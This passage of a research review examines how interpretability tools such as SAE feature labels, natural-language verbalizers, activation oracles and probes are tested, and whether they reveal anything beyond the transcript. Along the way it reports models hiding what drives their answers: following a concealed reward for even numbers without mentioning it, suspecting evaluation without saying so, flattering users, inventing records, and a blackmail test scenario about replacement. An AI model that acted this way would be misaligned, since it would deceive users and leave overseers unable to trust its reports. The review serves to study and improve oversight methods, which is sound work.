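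Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. On neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of input-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based kinds. On one set of Gemma 2 features, 49% of input-based descriptions passed the output test, compared with 57% and 55% for the output-based kinds. Descriptions that used both sources generally did best on both tests.

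Descriptions that are too broad can pass both tests. "Conflict" would probably beat two random features as easily as "war" would, and five sentences about conflict in general might well include one that activates the feature. The 49% is therefore worrying, because about half of these descriptions couldn't be matched to their feature's effects even when the alternatives were unrelated.

### Four scores for one description

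Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each description on four measures:

- Clarity is how well the unit's activations separate texts written to fit the description from random real texts. It is |2·AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Responsiveness uses the same formula on real texts, after a language model has rated whether each one contains the concept.
- Purity is the average precision on those rated texts, and falls when unrelated texts also activate the unit strongly.
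- Faithfulness is the effect on the model's writing.

For faithfulness, the researchers set the unit to several different strengths and let the model continue random texts. With *R*₀ as the share of continuations that contain the concept when the unit is at zero, and *R*ₘₐₓ as the largest share at any strength, the score is

max(*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀, 0) / (1 − *R*₀)

If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit set to zero and in 20% at the most effective strength, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. That is about the average for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons in the same model averaged about 0.01, so their descriptions predicted almost nothing about the text the model wrote, although they predicted fairly well when the neurons fired, scoring 0.67 on clarity and 0.74 on responsiveness.

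Part of the gap between neurons and features may come from differences in the interventions. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation by a range of factors, but set SAE features to multiples of their highest recorded activation. A neuron that is near zero on a random text stays near zero under any moderate factor, so the intervention may have changed many neurons only slightly.

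For features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE, the source of the description affected the measures differently:

| Description written from | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts (the paper's version) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Most activating texts (Neuronpedia's labels) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tokens that the feature's direction promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

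The descriptions from promoted tokens had the best faithfulness and the worst clarity, which agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The size of the lead in faithfulness is uncertain, because the descriptions in the first two rows score 0.17 elsewhere in the paper instead of 0.21. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little.

Explanations with high simulation scores had these faults too. Among the Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues had labelled, the 10% with the best simulation scores scored only slightly better than the average neuron on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

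Puri and colleagues acknowledge that FADE's faithfulness score is poorly suited to units that suppress a concept, and that they don't check whether the altered text is still grammatical and meaningful. The score is also the best result from several intervention strengths, so chance variation alone can push it above zero.

### Choosing features by activity or by effect

Researchers often look for features to steer with by finding ones whose activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether these features have the largest effects. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that uses only activations and outputs picked 39 features for this task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the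 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much as zeroing the top-ranked feature did.

Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing their results, but the overall figures agree with it. They estimate the effect of a small change Δ to an activation *h* as Δ · ∇*F*(*h*), where *F* is the model's score for the answer and ∇*F* is its gradient, the rate at which *F* changes with each number in *h*. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, this estimate correctly predicted whether zeroing a feature would raise or lower the score in 91% to 97% of the cases where zeroing had any effect. A linear probe's coefficients did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens, which probably explains why it did worse than chance.

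They also prove that more data of the same kind wouldn't generally solve the problem. Two functions from activations to outputs can agree on every natural activation but differ along a direction that natural activations never take. Any score based on observed activations and outputs would be the same for both functions, even though an edit along that direction would affect their outputs differently.

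*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) found a similar split on 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions built from activations were best at detecting a concept, while those built from gradients were generally best at changing the output. SAE features had the weakest average effect, moving the probability of the target word by 0.05.

They limit an intervention's strength by how much it harms the model's general ability to predict text, rather than by a fixed KL divergence. An intervention can have any strength that keeps 1/(1 + loss) at or above 99% of its original value, so a loss of 3.00 may rise to about 3.04. This guards against large effects that come only from damaging the model.

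Timing accounts for some of the SAE features' weakness. The researchers chose features by their activity at the target word, such as "she", but an intervention has to act before the model generates that word. Choosing features by their activity just before the target word raised the average effect only to 0.075, far below that of the gradient methods. Neither this study nor Guo and colleagues' scored written explanations, but most labels are based on the texts where a feature is most active, and in this study activity was a poor guide to a feature's causal effect.

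### Damage, unused routes and partial truths

When an edit does change the output, the explanation may still be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. One is specific to SAEs, which never rebuild an activation perfectly. If a researcher changes a feature's coefficient and replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the model also loses everything that the SAE failed to capture. The remedy is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

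*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *D* is the SAE's dictionary, and *z* and *z*′ are the coefficients before and after the edit.

An edit can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues take this case from work by Makelov and others. Suppose the number *a* is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones but has no influence on the output, while *b* strongly influences the output but is always 0 in normal use. A direction that gives *a* and *b* equal weight separates positive texts from negative ones, because *a* does. Giving a negative text, where (*a*, *b*) is (−1, 0), a positive text's value along this direction adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The output changes because *b* is no longer 0, although *b* plays no part in how the unedited model handles sentiment.

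Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two features do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both.

A true but incomplete description can also pass a causal test. Suppose a unit promotes bracketed references of every kind, including those in scientific articles. If the tester uses only legal prompts, amplifying the unit will produce more court citations, and "promotes court citations" will look right. Measuring effects on other kinds of text would reveal the omission. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend edits that should have no effect, control edits of the same size, and replacement values that occur naturally.

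### Steering with an edited description

In the rhyming couplet about a carrot, the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, should point from a rabbit rhyme towards a mouse rhyme. They added it to the real activation *h* at the line break:

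*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor *α* sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at about 50%. Some other completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

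A more direct version of the test replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, scaled to the original activation's norm. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure on Opus could therefore come from testing the wrong layer, a plan spread over several tokens, or a poor reconstruction.

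Even the successes are ambiguous. Because the edited text contains the word "mouse", the added vector might make "mouse" more likely in any context, whether or not the model had a plan to change. Rescaling adds to this concern because the formula gives Δ the same length however little the edit moved the reconstruction. At *α* = 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation would turn it by about 27 degrees. So successful steering doesn't show that the original reconstruction depended much on the claim about a rabbit. A useful control would be to add the same vector at a line break where the model has no reason to plan a rabbit rhyme. If "mouse" appeared there too, the effect would be weak evidence for the original description.

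The other edit avoids the problem of the planted word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula that rewarded even numbers in the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message). Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward for even numbers did appear in the verbalizer's text.

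Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions, and added it at a single token, the formula's closing bracket. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was a number.

This is stronger evidence because the new answer does not appear in the edit. It is not obvious why a vector that only promoted the word "penalty" would produce odd numbers. The effect makes sense if, as the description implies, the model represents which answers earn a reward and uses that to choose. The result with the random vector also makes it unlikely that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect.

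The choice of task is still a weakness. The user asked for an odd number, and the model also gives one when it knows of no reward. A vector that only erased the information about the reward would therefore have the same result as one that turned the reward into a penalty. Changing the text to say that no reward applies, and comparing the two vectors, would help to separate these explanations. The behaviour is also fragile, since its rate depends on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers report that it doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

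### Putting a concept into the state

A test can also run in the other direction, by making a known change to the state and checking whether the description reflects it. Bazzani and Mossing made a vector for each of 58 concepts from 64 pairs of contrasting passages written for the purpose. They left out xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. This check is sensible because it would be unfair to penalize a verbalizer for missing a concept that the vector failed to convey.

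The researchers added each vector at layer 12 while the model read 48 ordinary web documents, let the later layers run as usual, and gave the resulting activations to the verbalizer. A judge decided whether the verbalizer's text was noticeably about the vector's concept. The concept can't be inferred from the document, so a verbalizer that only guessed at the document's content would rarely name it.

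The standard verbalizer, trained on layer 24, named the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A description can therefore miss a concept that is present in the model because the verbalizer was given activations from the wrong layer. A version given 28 layers at once was more sensitive, although Bazzani and Mossing note that this is unsurprising when the concept is injected at layer 12.

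Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that a judge could confirm made it less sensitive to injected concepts, probably because an injected concept is present in the state but not in the text the judge checked. Improving accuracy about the input can therefore reduce accuracy about the state.

The main confound is again the strength of the added vector. In the standard test, it is as long as a typical activation at that layer, so adding it at a right angle to a typical activation would rotate that activation by 45 degrees. Naturally occurring concepts may be much fainter, so success on this test doesn't guarantee that a verbalizer would detect them. The score also measures only whether the description mentions the concept, so a description can get full credit even if it makes several false claims or misstates the concept's role in the model's behaviour.

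### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure of evaluation awareness by making three changes that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious that it was being tested, then looking at whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They again counted a response as aware if any of its 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The descriptions showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The difference is in the expected direction, but tests differ from real conversations in many other ways, and a verbalizer might recognise the format of a well-known test even if the model had concluded nothing from it.

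In the next test, the user prompts of 11 evaluations were rewritten to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. Keeping the task the same removes some of the differences between tests and real use, but the wording still changes, and the descriptions might follow only the wording.

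The third change was to steer the model. The researchers subtracted the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt saying that the model was being tested, and added the difference at every layer. They used a strength of 0.1, meaning a tenth of the typical activation length at the middle layer, which generally kept the model's writing coherent. On all six evaluations, steering towards testing raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it, even where the model never mentioned a test. In a separate set of nine evaluations, the model showed almost no awareness on six before steering. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the researchers steered harder away from testing.

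Steering doesn't change the prompt, so it is the best evidence of the three that the descriptions depend on the model's state. Steering with both signs also partly serves as a random-vector control, because general disruption would be unlikely to raise awareness in one direction and lower it in the other. However, the vector comes from a prompt that mentions testing, so it may represent the topic of testing as well as, or instead of, the belief that a test is under way. A verbalizer that accurately reported the topic but described it as a belief would therefore pass the test.

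Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as useful only for comparisons. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% chance to being tested, and the threshold of one token in 50 is arbitrary. The measure can also miss awareness that is explicit in the model's response. In one evaluation, where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, the idea that this might be a test appeared more often in the model's written responses than in the descriptions. Sampling 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the difference, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark didn't mention a test.

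## Whether a description adds anything to the text the model read

When a verbalizer correctly names the country that Alice comes from, it may have read the country from the activation, or it may have recovered only her name and supplied the country from its own knowledge. In the second case, the verbalizer takes a shortcut that researchers call text inversion, in which it recovers the input from the activation and then answers from the input.

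The usual control is a transcript-only baseline, a predictor that reads the same text as the studied model but sees none of its activations. It shows how much of a score can be achieved without the tool, as does a rule that ignores the explanation in a fuzzing test.

### What the transcript settles

Denamganaï extends the definition of what an activation settles to anything, *X*, that a reader might see of a run, such as the transcript or a probe's output. The claims that *X* settles are the ones true of every run that would have looked the same to that reader:

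*A_X*(*x*) = ⋂ { *A*(*π*′) : *X*(*π*′) = *x* }

Here *x* is what the reader saw, *π*′ is a possible run (the weights, the input and the computation), and *A*(*π*′) is the set of claims true of that run. The claim "the tenant wants a deposit back" follows from the transcript because it is true of every run on this email, but "the model is preparing to cite English law" doesn't, because a different model could read the same email and prepare something else.

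Reading activations in addition to the transcript can therefore help only with claims that the transcript leaves open. Someone who reads only the activations may even do worse than a transcript reader on claims about the text.

The definition depends only on what an input determines, however hard that is to work out. If the weights are known and fixed, the transcript determines every activation, and a reader with enough computing power could recover them by running the model again. A description can still help a weak reader notice something already in the text.

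### Benchmarks that need no activations

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests a transcript-only baseline on a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. The paper studies two methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a copy of the model while the copy reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is". LIT, from the LatentQA work, reads the activations of a whole layer. The benchmark asks for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and an answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens.

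| Method | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The same model, reading only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat a model that read only the question and the text. This baseline was at a disadvantage, because chat models tend to write long responses and can run out of tokens before giving the answer.

A tie doesn't show how the verbalizers got their answers, so the researchers tested whether the input text could be recovered from the activations. They trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model that saw no activations. With reconstructions from a whole layer, Llama averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as LIT. With reconstructions from a single token, the best version averaged about 0.3, somewhat below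 Patchscopes, though Patchscopes was allowed one attempt per verbalizer layer and counted as correct if any was right. Enough text can therefore be recovered from the activations to explain LIT's score, but the test can't show that LIT relied on it.

### Facts that only the studied model knows

Li and colleagues tested whether the information in a verbalizer's descriptions comes from the studied model or from the verbalizer itself. They invented people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They then fine-tuned the studied model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people.

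In the first version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with each name. LIT gave the right country for 72% of the questions, and a model that read only the question was right on 36%. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT fell to 3%. Its answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the studied model had learned, so they came mostly from LIT's own associations with the names. In the third version, the countries, foods and games were invented too, and both methods scored zero on every attribute.

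To check whether the verbalizer failed because it couldn't name unfamiliar things, the researchers trained it on invented facts of the same kind before teaching it to read activations. It still scored zero. A linear probe averaged 25% on the same questions, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations did contain some of the information. The probe's accuracy was low even though it had the easier task of choosing from at most ten labels, while the verbalizer had to write the word. The verbalizer may therefore have failed partly because the activations contained little of the information.

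The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, is more cautious about the benchmarks, describing them as tests that "may not be ideal" and that verbalizers "can" pass without access to the model's internals. The result about the verbalizer's own knowledge remains. However, Patchscopes and LIT predate natural language autoencoders, and later verbalizers have done better at reading facts that only the studied model knows.

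### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a user's questions about an activation. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a test on secret-word models like those that Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied. The oracle reads the activations at the token that opens the model's turn and answers the question "What is the secret word?" It can't have learned the word in training, which used only the original model, and the word doesn't appear in the conversation. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles beat every other method on two of three such tests. In Denamganaï's terms, the secret is a claim that the activation may settle but the transcript doesn't.

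Oracles have been much less useful on ordinary models. About 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples require predicting the words before or after a given position, which directly trains them to do text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that text inversion explains many of their apparent successes.

The researchers queried an oracle 77 times about reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written on mathematics, physics and logic problems. A judge classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle identified the right kind of mathematics but described a different problem, arranging the letters in "BANANA". Natural language autoencoders make similar errors when they produce false names and sums.

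On three tasks where recovering the nearby text can't help, the oracles were at or near chance:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.
- The oracle had to recognise reasoning in which the model had changed its answer to please the user but never mentioned the user.
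- The oracle had to report whether the model was missing information. The team collected 54 neutral phrases that occurred both in answers to complete problems and in answers to problems with a key fact removed. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 cases and never identified the missing fact.

Some evidence points the other way. At about 2,300 points where the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the team also asked the oracle why. Roughly 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the team removed the ones that a language model could infer from the preceding text. But when the team edited the earlier reasoning so that the model gave up for a different reason, every answer that changed to the new reason repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle was reading.

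In another test, the team weakly steered the model towards talking like a pirate. Its output barely changed, and a language model given only that output did not detect the steering, but the oracle's answers reflected it.

### AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, released AObench, a set of tests designed to resist text inversion. In one test, the oracle gets the same tokens from two different contexts and is scored on whether its answers differ meaningfully. In others, it must report a hidden number, a missing fact, or the answer the model would give if someone interrupted the model's reasoning. Separate tests measure vagueness and hallucination.

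The first test rules out an oracle that relies only on the tokens it is reading. But an activation can carry words from earlier in the conversation, so an oracle could pass by recovering words that anyone with the transcript could already read. Passing therefore shows that the answer depends on the activation, but the answer may still add nothing to the transcript.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data to make text inversion less rewarding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the studied model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the average AObench score, on a scale where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. With further changes, such as giving the oracle five layers at once, the average reached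 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so vagueness is still a serious problem.

The team found that some earlier results had understated what oracles can do. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether the model was flattering the user, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, because it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier near-chance result, since the first team also computed an AUC and got 0.60, though on only 20 transcripts and with a larger model. Neither figure shows an advantage over reading the conversation, in which the user's preference is visible.

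The oracle also scored higher when it received more activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its mind, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text at about 20 activations and beat it at 50. This is one of the few direct improvements over a transcript-only baseline, although 2.10 is a low score and Qwen3-8B is a weak reader.

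Repeated sampling can filter out some false answers. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

A stricter baseline would train a copy of the model on the same questions but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the copy did about as well as the oracle. They don't treat the result as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better at monitoring a model than a copy trained to read the text.

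### Author attributes, hints and fabrications

The best evidence that descriptions of an unmodified model can help a reader comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They looked for knowledge that a model may use to predict text but can't readily report. They chose a blogger's age group, the native language of someone writing in English, and the period when a book was written. They removed documents that revealed the answer, which left 849 to 996 documents for each attribute.

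Qwen3-8B then guessed the attribute either from the document or from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of a few randomly chosen activations. The researchers worded the question 32 ways, in case a poor wording lowered the model's accuracy. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B guessed more accurately from the descriptions than from the document.

Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did even better from the document alone. The evidence was therefore in the text, and the descriptions made it easier for a weaker model to use. On these questions, an auditor who already has a strong model to read the transcripts would gain little from the descriptions.

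It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the activations. The verbalizer may have learned to mention style and period, which the ordinary Qwen3-8B leaves out, from the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for its warm start. Training a copy of Qwen3-8B to write such summaries from the text would separate the effect of this training from that of the activations.

The hint test is about whether a misleading mark changed Qwen3-8B's answer, which is closer to a question the transcript leaves open. It has 438 cases where the mark changed the answer and 438 where Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer without it, matched for difficulty. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving. Giving the verbalizer more layers or more of the preceding activations didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about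 what the model would have done otherwise.

In the researchers' fabrication test, a judge looks for signs that Qwen3-8B represents an invented record as invented. The test draws on 62 office tasks and uses only cases where the model didn't admit the invention. The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication. But a careful reader of the transcript could probably notice that the invented value has no source. A success shows that the verbalizer can reveal a fabrication, and showing that it reveals more than the text does would require a transcript-only baseline. The scores also varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare verbalizers.

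### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interpretability tools help someone predict how a model would have behaved if the prompt had been different. The experiment centres on a comparison with a transcript-only baseline.

In one of the researchers' cases, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were a cause of the error.

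The researchers built CHIVE, a system that finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause and collects 30 new responses to each edited version. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the rates before and after an edit can be compared.

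Each test item claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard items that fall in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because Claude had selected each of those edits as promising enough to try.

The gap between the thresholds protects against sampling noise. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The "false" labels are less secure, because an edit with a real effect of 30 points could produce a measured change of 15 or less about one time in nine. The researchers also reran the edits and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up.

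In the condition without tools, a predictor reads the transcript and the claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In the other conditions, it can also call one of three tools up to five times. With the first, it can ask an activation oracle about part of the transcript. With the other two, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call and receives either a natural language autoencoder's descriptions or the labels of the 15 most active SAE features at each token. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

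| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Labelled SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of calls or tokens changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004 from the baseline, and no difference was distinguishable from zero.

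The autoencoder's descriptions reversed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so Opus didn't simply ignore the tools. More than four-fifths of these reversals were to "the edit will have no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In individual cases, the descriptions sometimes helped Opus and sometimes misled it. In one, Gemma wrongly explained the code fragment `*&a5` as a way to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The descriptions mentioned optimisation at every token of the explanation but nothing specific to the surrounding code, so Opus switched to the correct view that Gemma had memorised the association. In another case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch,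 copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

### Why the descriptions didn't help

A useful description for this task would connect a feature of the prompt to the behaviour, as in "the parameter names are causing the error". Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for such statements in the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, and it found one for only three claims (0.6%). Including the descriptions of every token, instead of only the tokens Opus chose, raised this to 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript.

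Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, which suggests they repeated what the text already showed.

The activations might not contain the missing connection, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or trace its computation. Or they might contain it, but current tools don't extract it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. The researchers didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

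Despite this null result, the same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where an investigator has to discover something that researchers hid in a model by fine-tuning it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning leaves content in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. With a secret-word model, an auditor can list the concepts active at the start of the model's turn and pick out the one that appears nowhere in the text. The cause of Gemma's coding error doesn't stand out in this way because it is an ordinary part of the prompt. A good result on a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that a tool will explain an ordinary model's behaviour.

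Descriptions may add little even as a source of hypotheses, which is how their developers use them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on the four main case studies in Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving its cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. The weakest result was Claude Opus 4.5's on the model that answered English questions in Russian, where its first guess was the published cause in only three attempts.

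This weakens the case studies as evidence that verbalizers produce ideas nobody would otherwise have had, though the researchers wrote the summaries knowing the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. The descriptions can still help an investigator with five guesses decide which to pursue first. A verbalizer can also flag something odd in a transcript that looks normal, whereas a person has to notice a behaviour before asking what caused it.

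Anyone who can run the model can also run the edited prompt, so the test is useful only as a proxy for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether the model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. A tool that fails on prompt edits could still be right about such a suspicion, but the failure removes one reason to trust it on that question.

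### What the original run adds

All these tests combine two questions: whether the activations contain anything beyond the text, and whether a verbalizer can put it into words. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied the first question without using written descriptions.

The researchers gave four models posts from people asking whether they had been in the wrong, along with the user's own opinion. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the opinion. The monitor is a small add-on that switches on after the conversation ends and reads the model's stored internal state. The researchers trained one monitor on the original run and others on runs altered in one way, with a paraphrased post, the whole conversation pasted into a single message, or an extra system prompt.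 Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

Monitors trained on the original run had an average AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model. The best of the altered versions reached 0.95 to 0.97. The original run was always better, but by at most 0.014. A small gap makes sense, because a model that reads the same words again will compute much the same thing. The gap doesn't show that a reader without access to activations would do as well, since all of these monitors used them.

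The advantage was often larger on posts where paraphrasing changed whether the user's opinion had mattered. In those cases, the wording is a poor guide to what the model did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing how well a model's own activations and another model's activations predicted whether the first model's answers were correct. Where the models disagreed, the model's own activations predicted correctness better on factual questions but not on mathematics. An average over all questions can hide such an advantage, because models mostly get the same questions right.

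Denamganaï proposes steering the model into two different internal states while leaving the transcript unchanged, then asking which description fits which state. Someone who read only the transcript could only guess, so anyone who did better than chance would have to be using the activations. The pirate test came close, but used a single concept. A researcher would also need separate evidence that the steering had produced the intended states, and would need to check that the steered activations still resemble those the verbalizer was trained on.

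## Free text, probes and dictionary features on the same questions

Verbalizers can produce made-up details, while probes and SAEs are limited to a fixed set of labels or features. To find out which limitation is worse, researchers have to test all three tools on the same questions. Probes and SAEs can also score well for bad reasons, so a comparison has to start with how researchers score them.

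### Scoring a probe

Researchers train a probe on some labelled activations and score it on others, usually by AUC. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probe designs on yes-or-no classification datasets. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, had a median AUC of 0.944 in earlier work. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had a median of 0.975.

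The paper's own linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.814, which the researchers attribute to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Those settings lowered the linear probe's AUC by about four times as much as the attention design raised it. A low AUC is therefore weak evidence that an activation lacks the information. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a well-trained linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form.

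A high AUC can mislead too. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) warns that a probe can overstate what a network represents, because the probe may learn to solve the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed one remedy in 2019, called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which label. Suppose a small probe scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, while a larger probe scores 96% and 90%. The small probe is much better evidence about the network, despite its slightly lower accuracy on the real labels.

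The held-out examples may also share something with the training examples that is unrelated to the label. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words that it had to use without saying. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when a copy was answering an unrelated request. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise the copy rather than the word, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge. Since each word had four copies, testing the probes on copies they had never seen could show which they had learned.

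A probe shows at most that information is present, not that the model uses it. Dingeto trained a small model so that probes could read chosen words from one layer very accurately, then found that intervening on that layer barely changed the model's behaviour.

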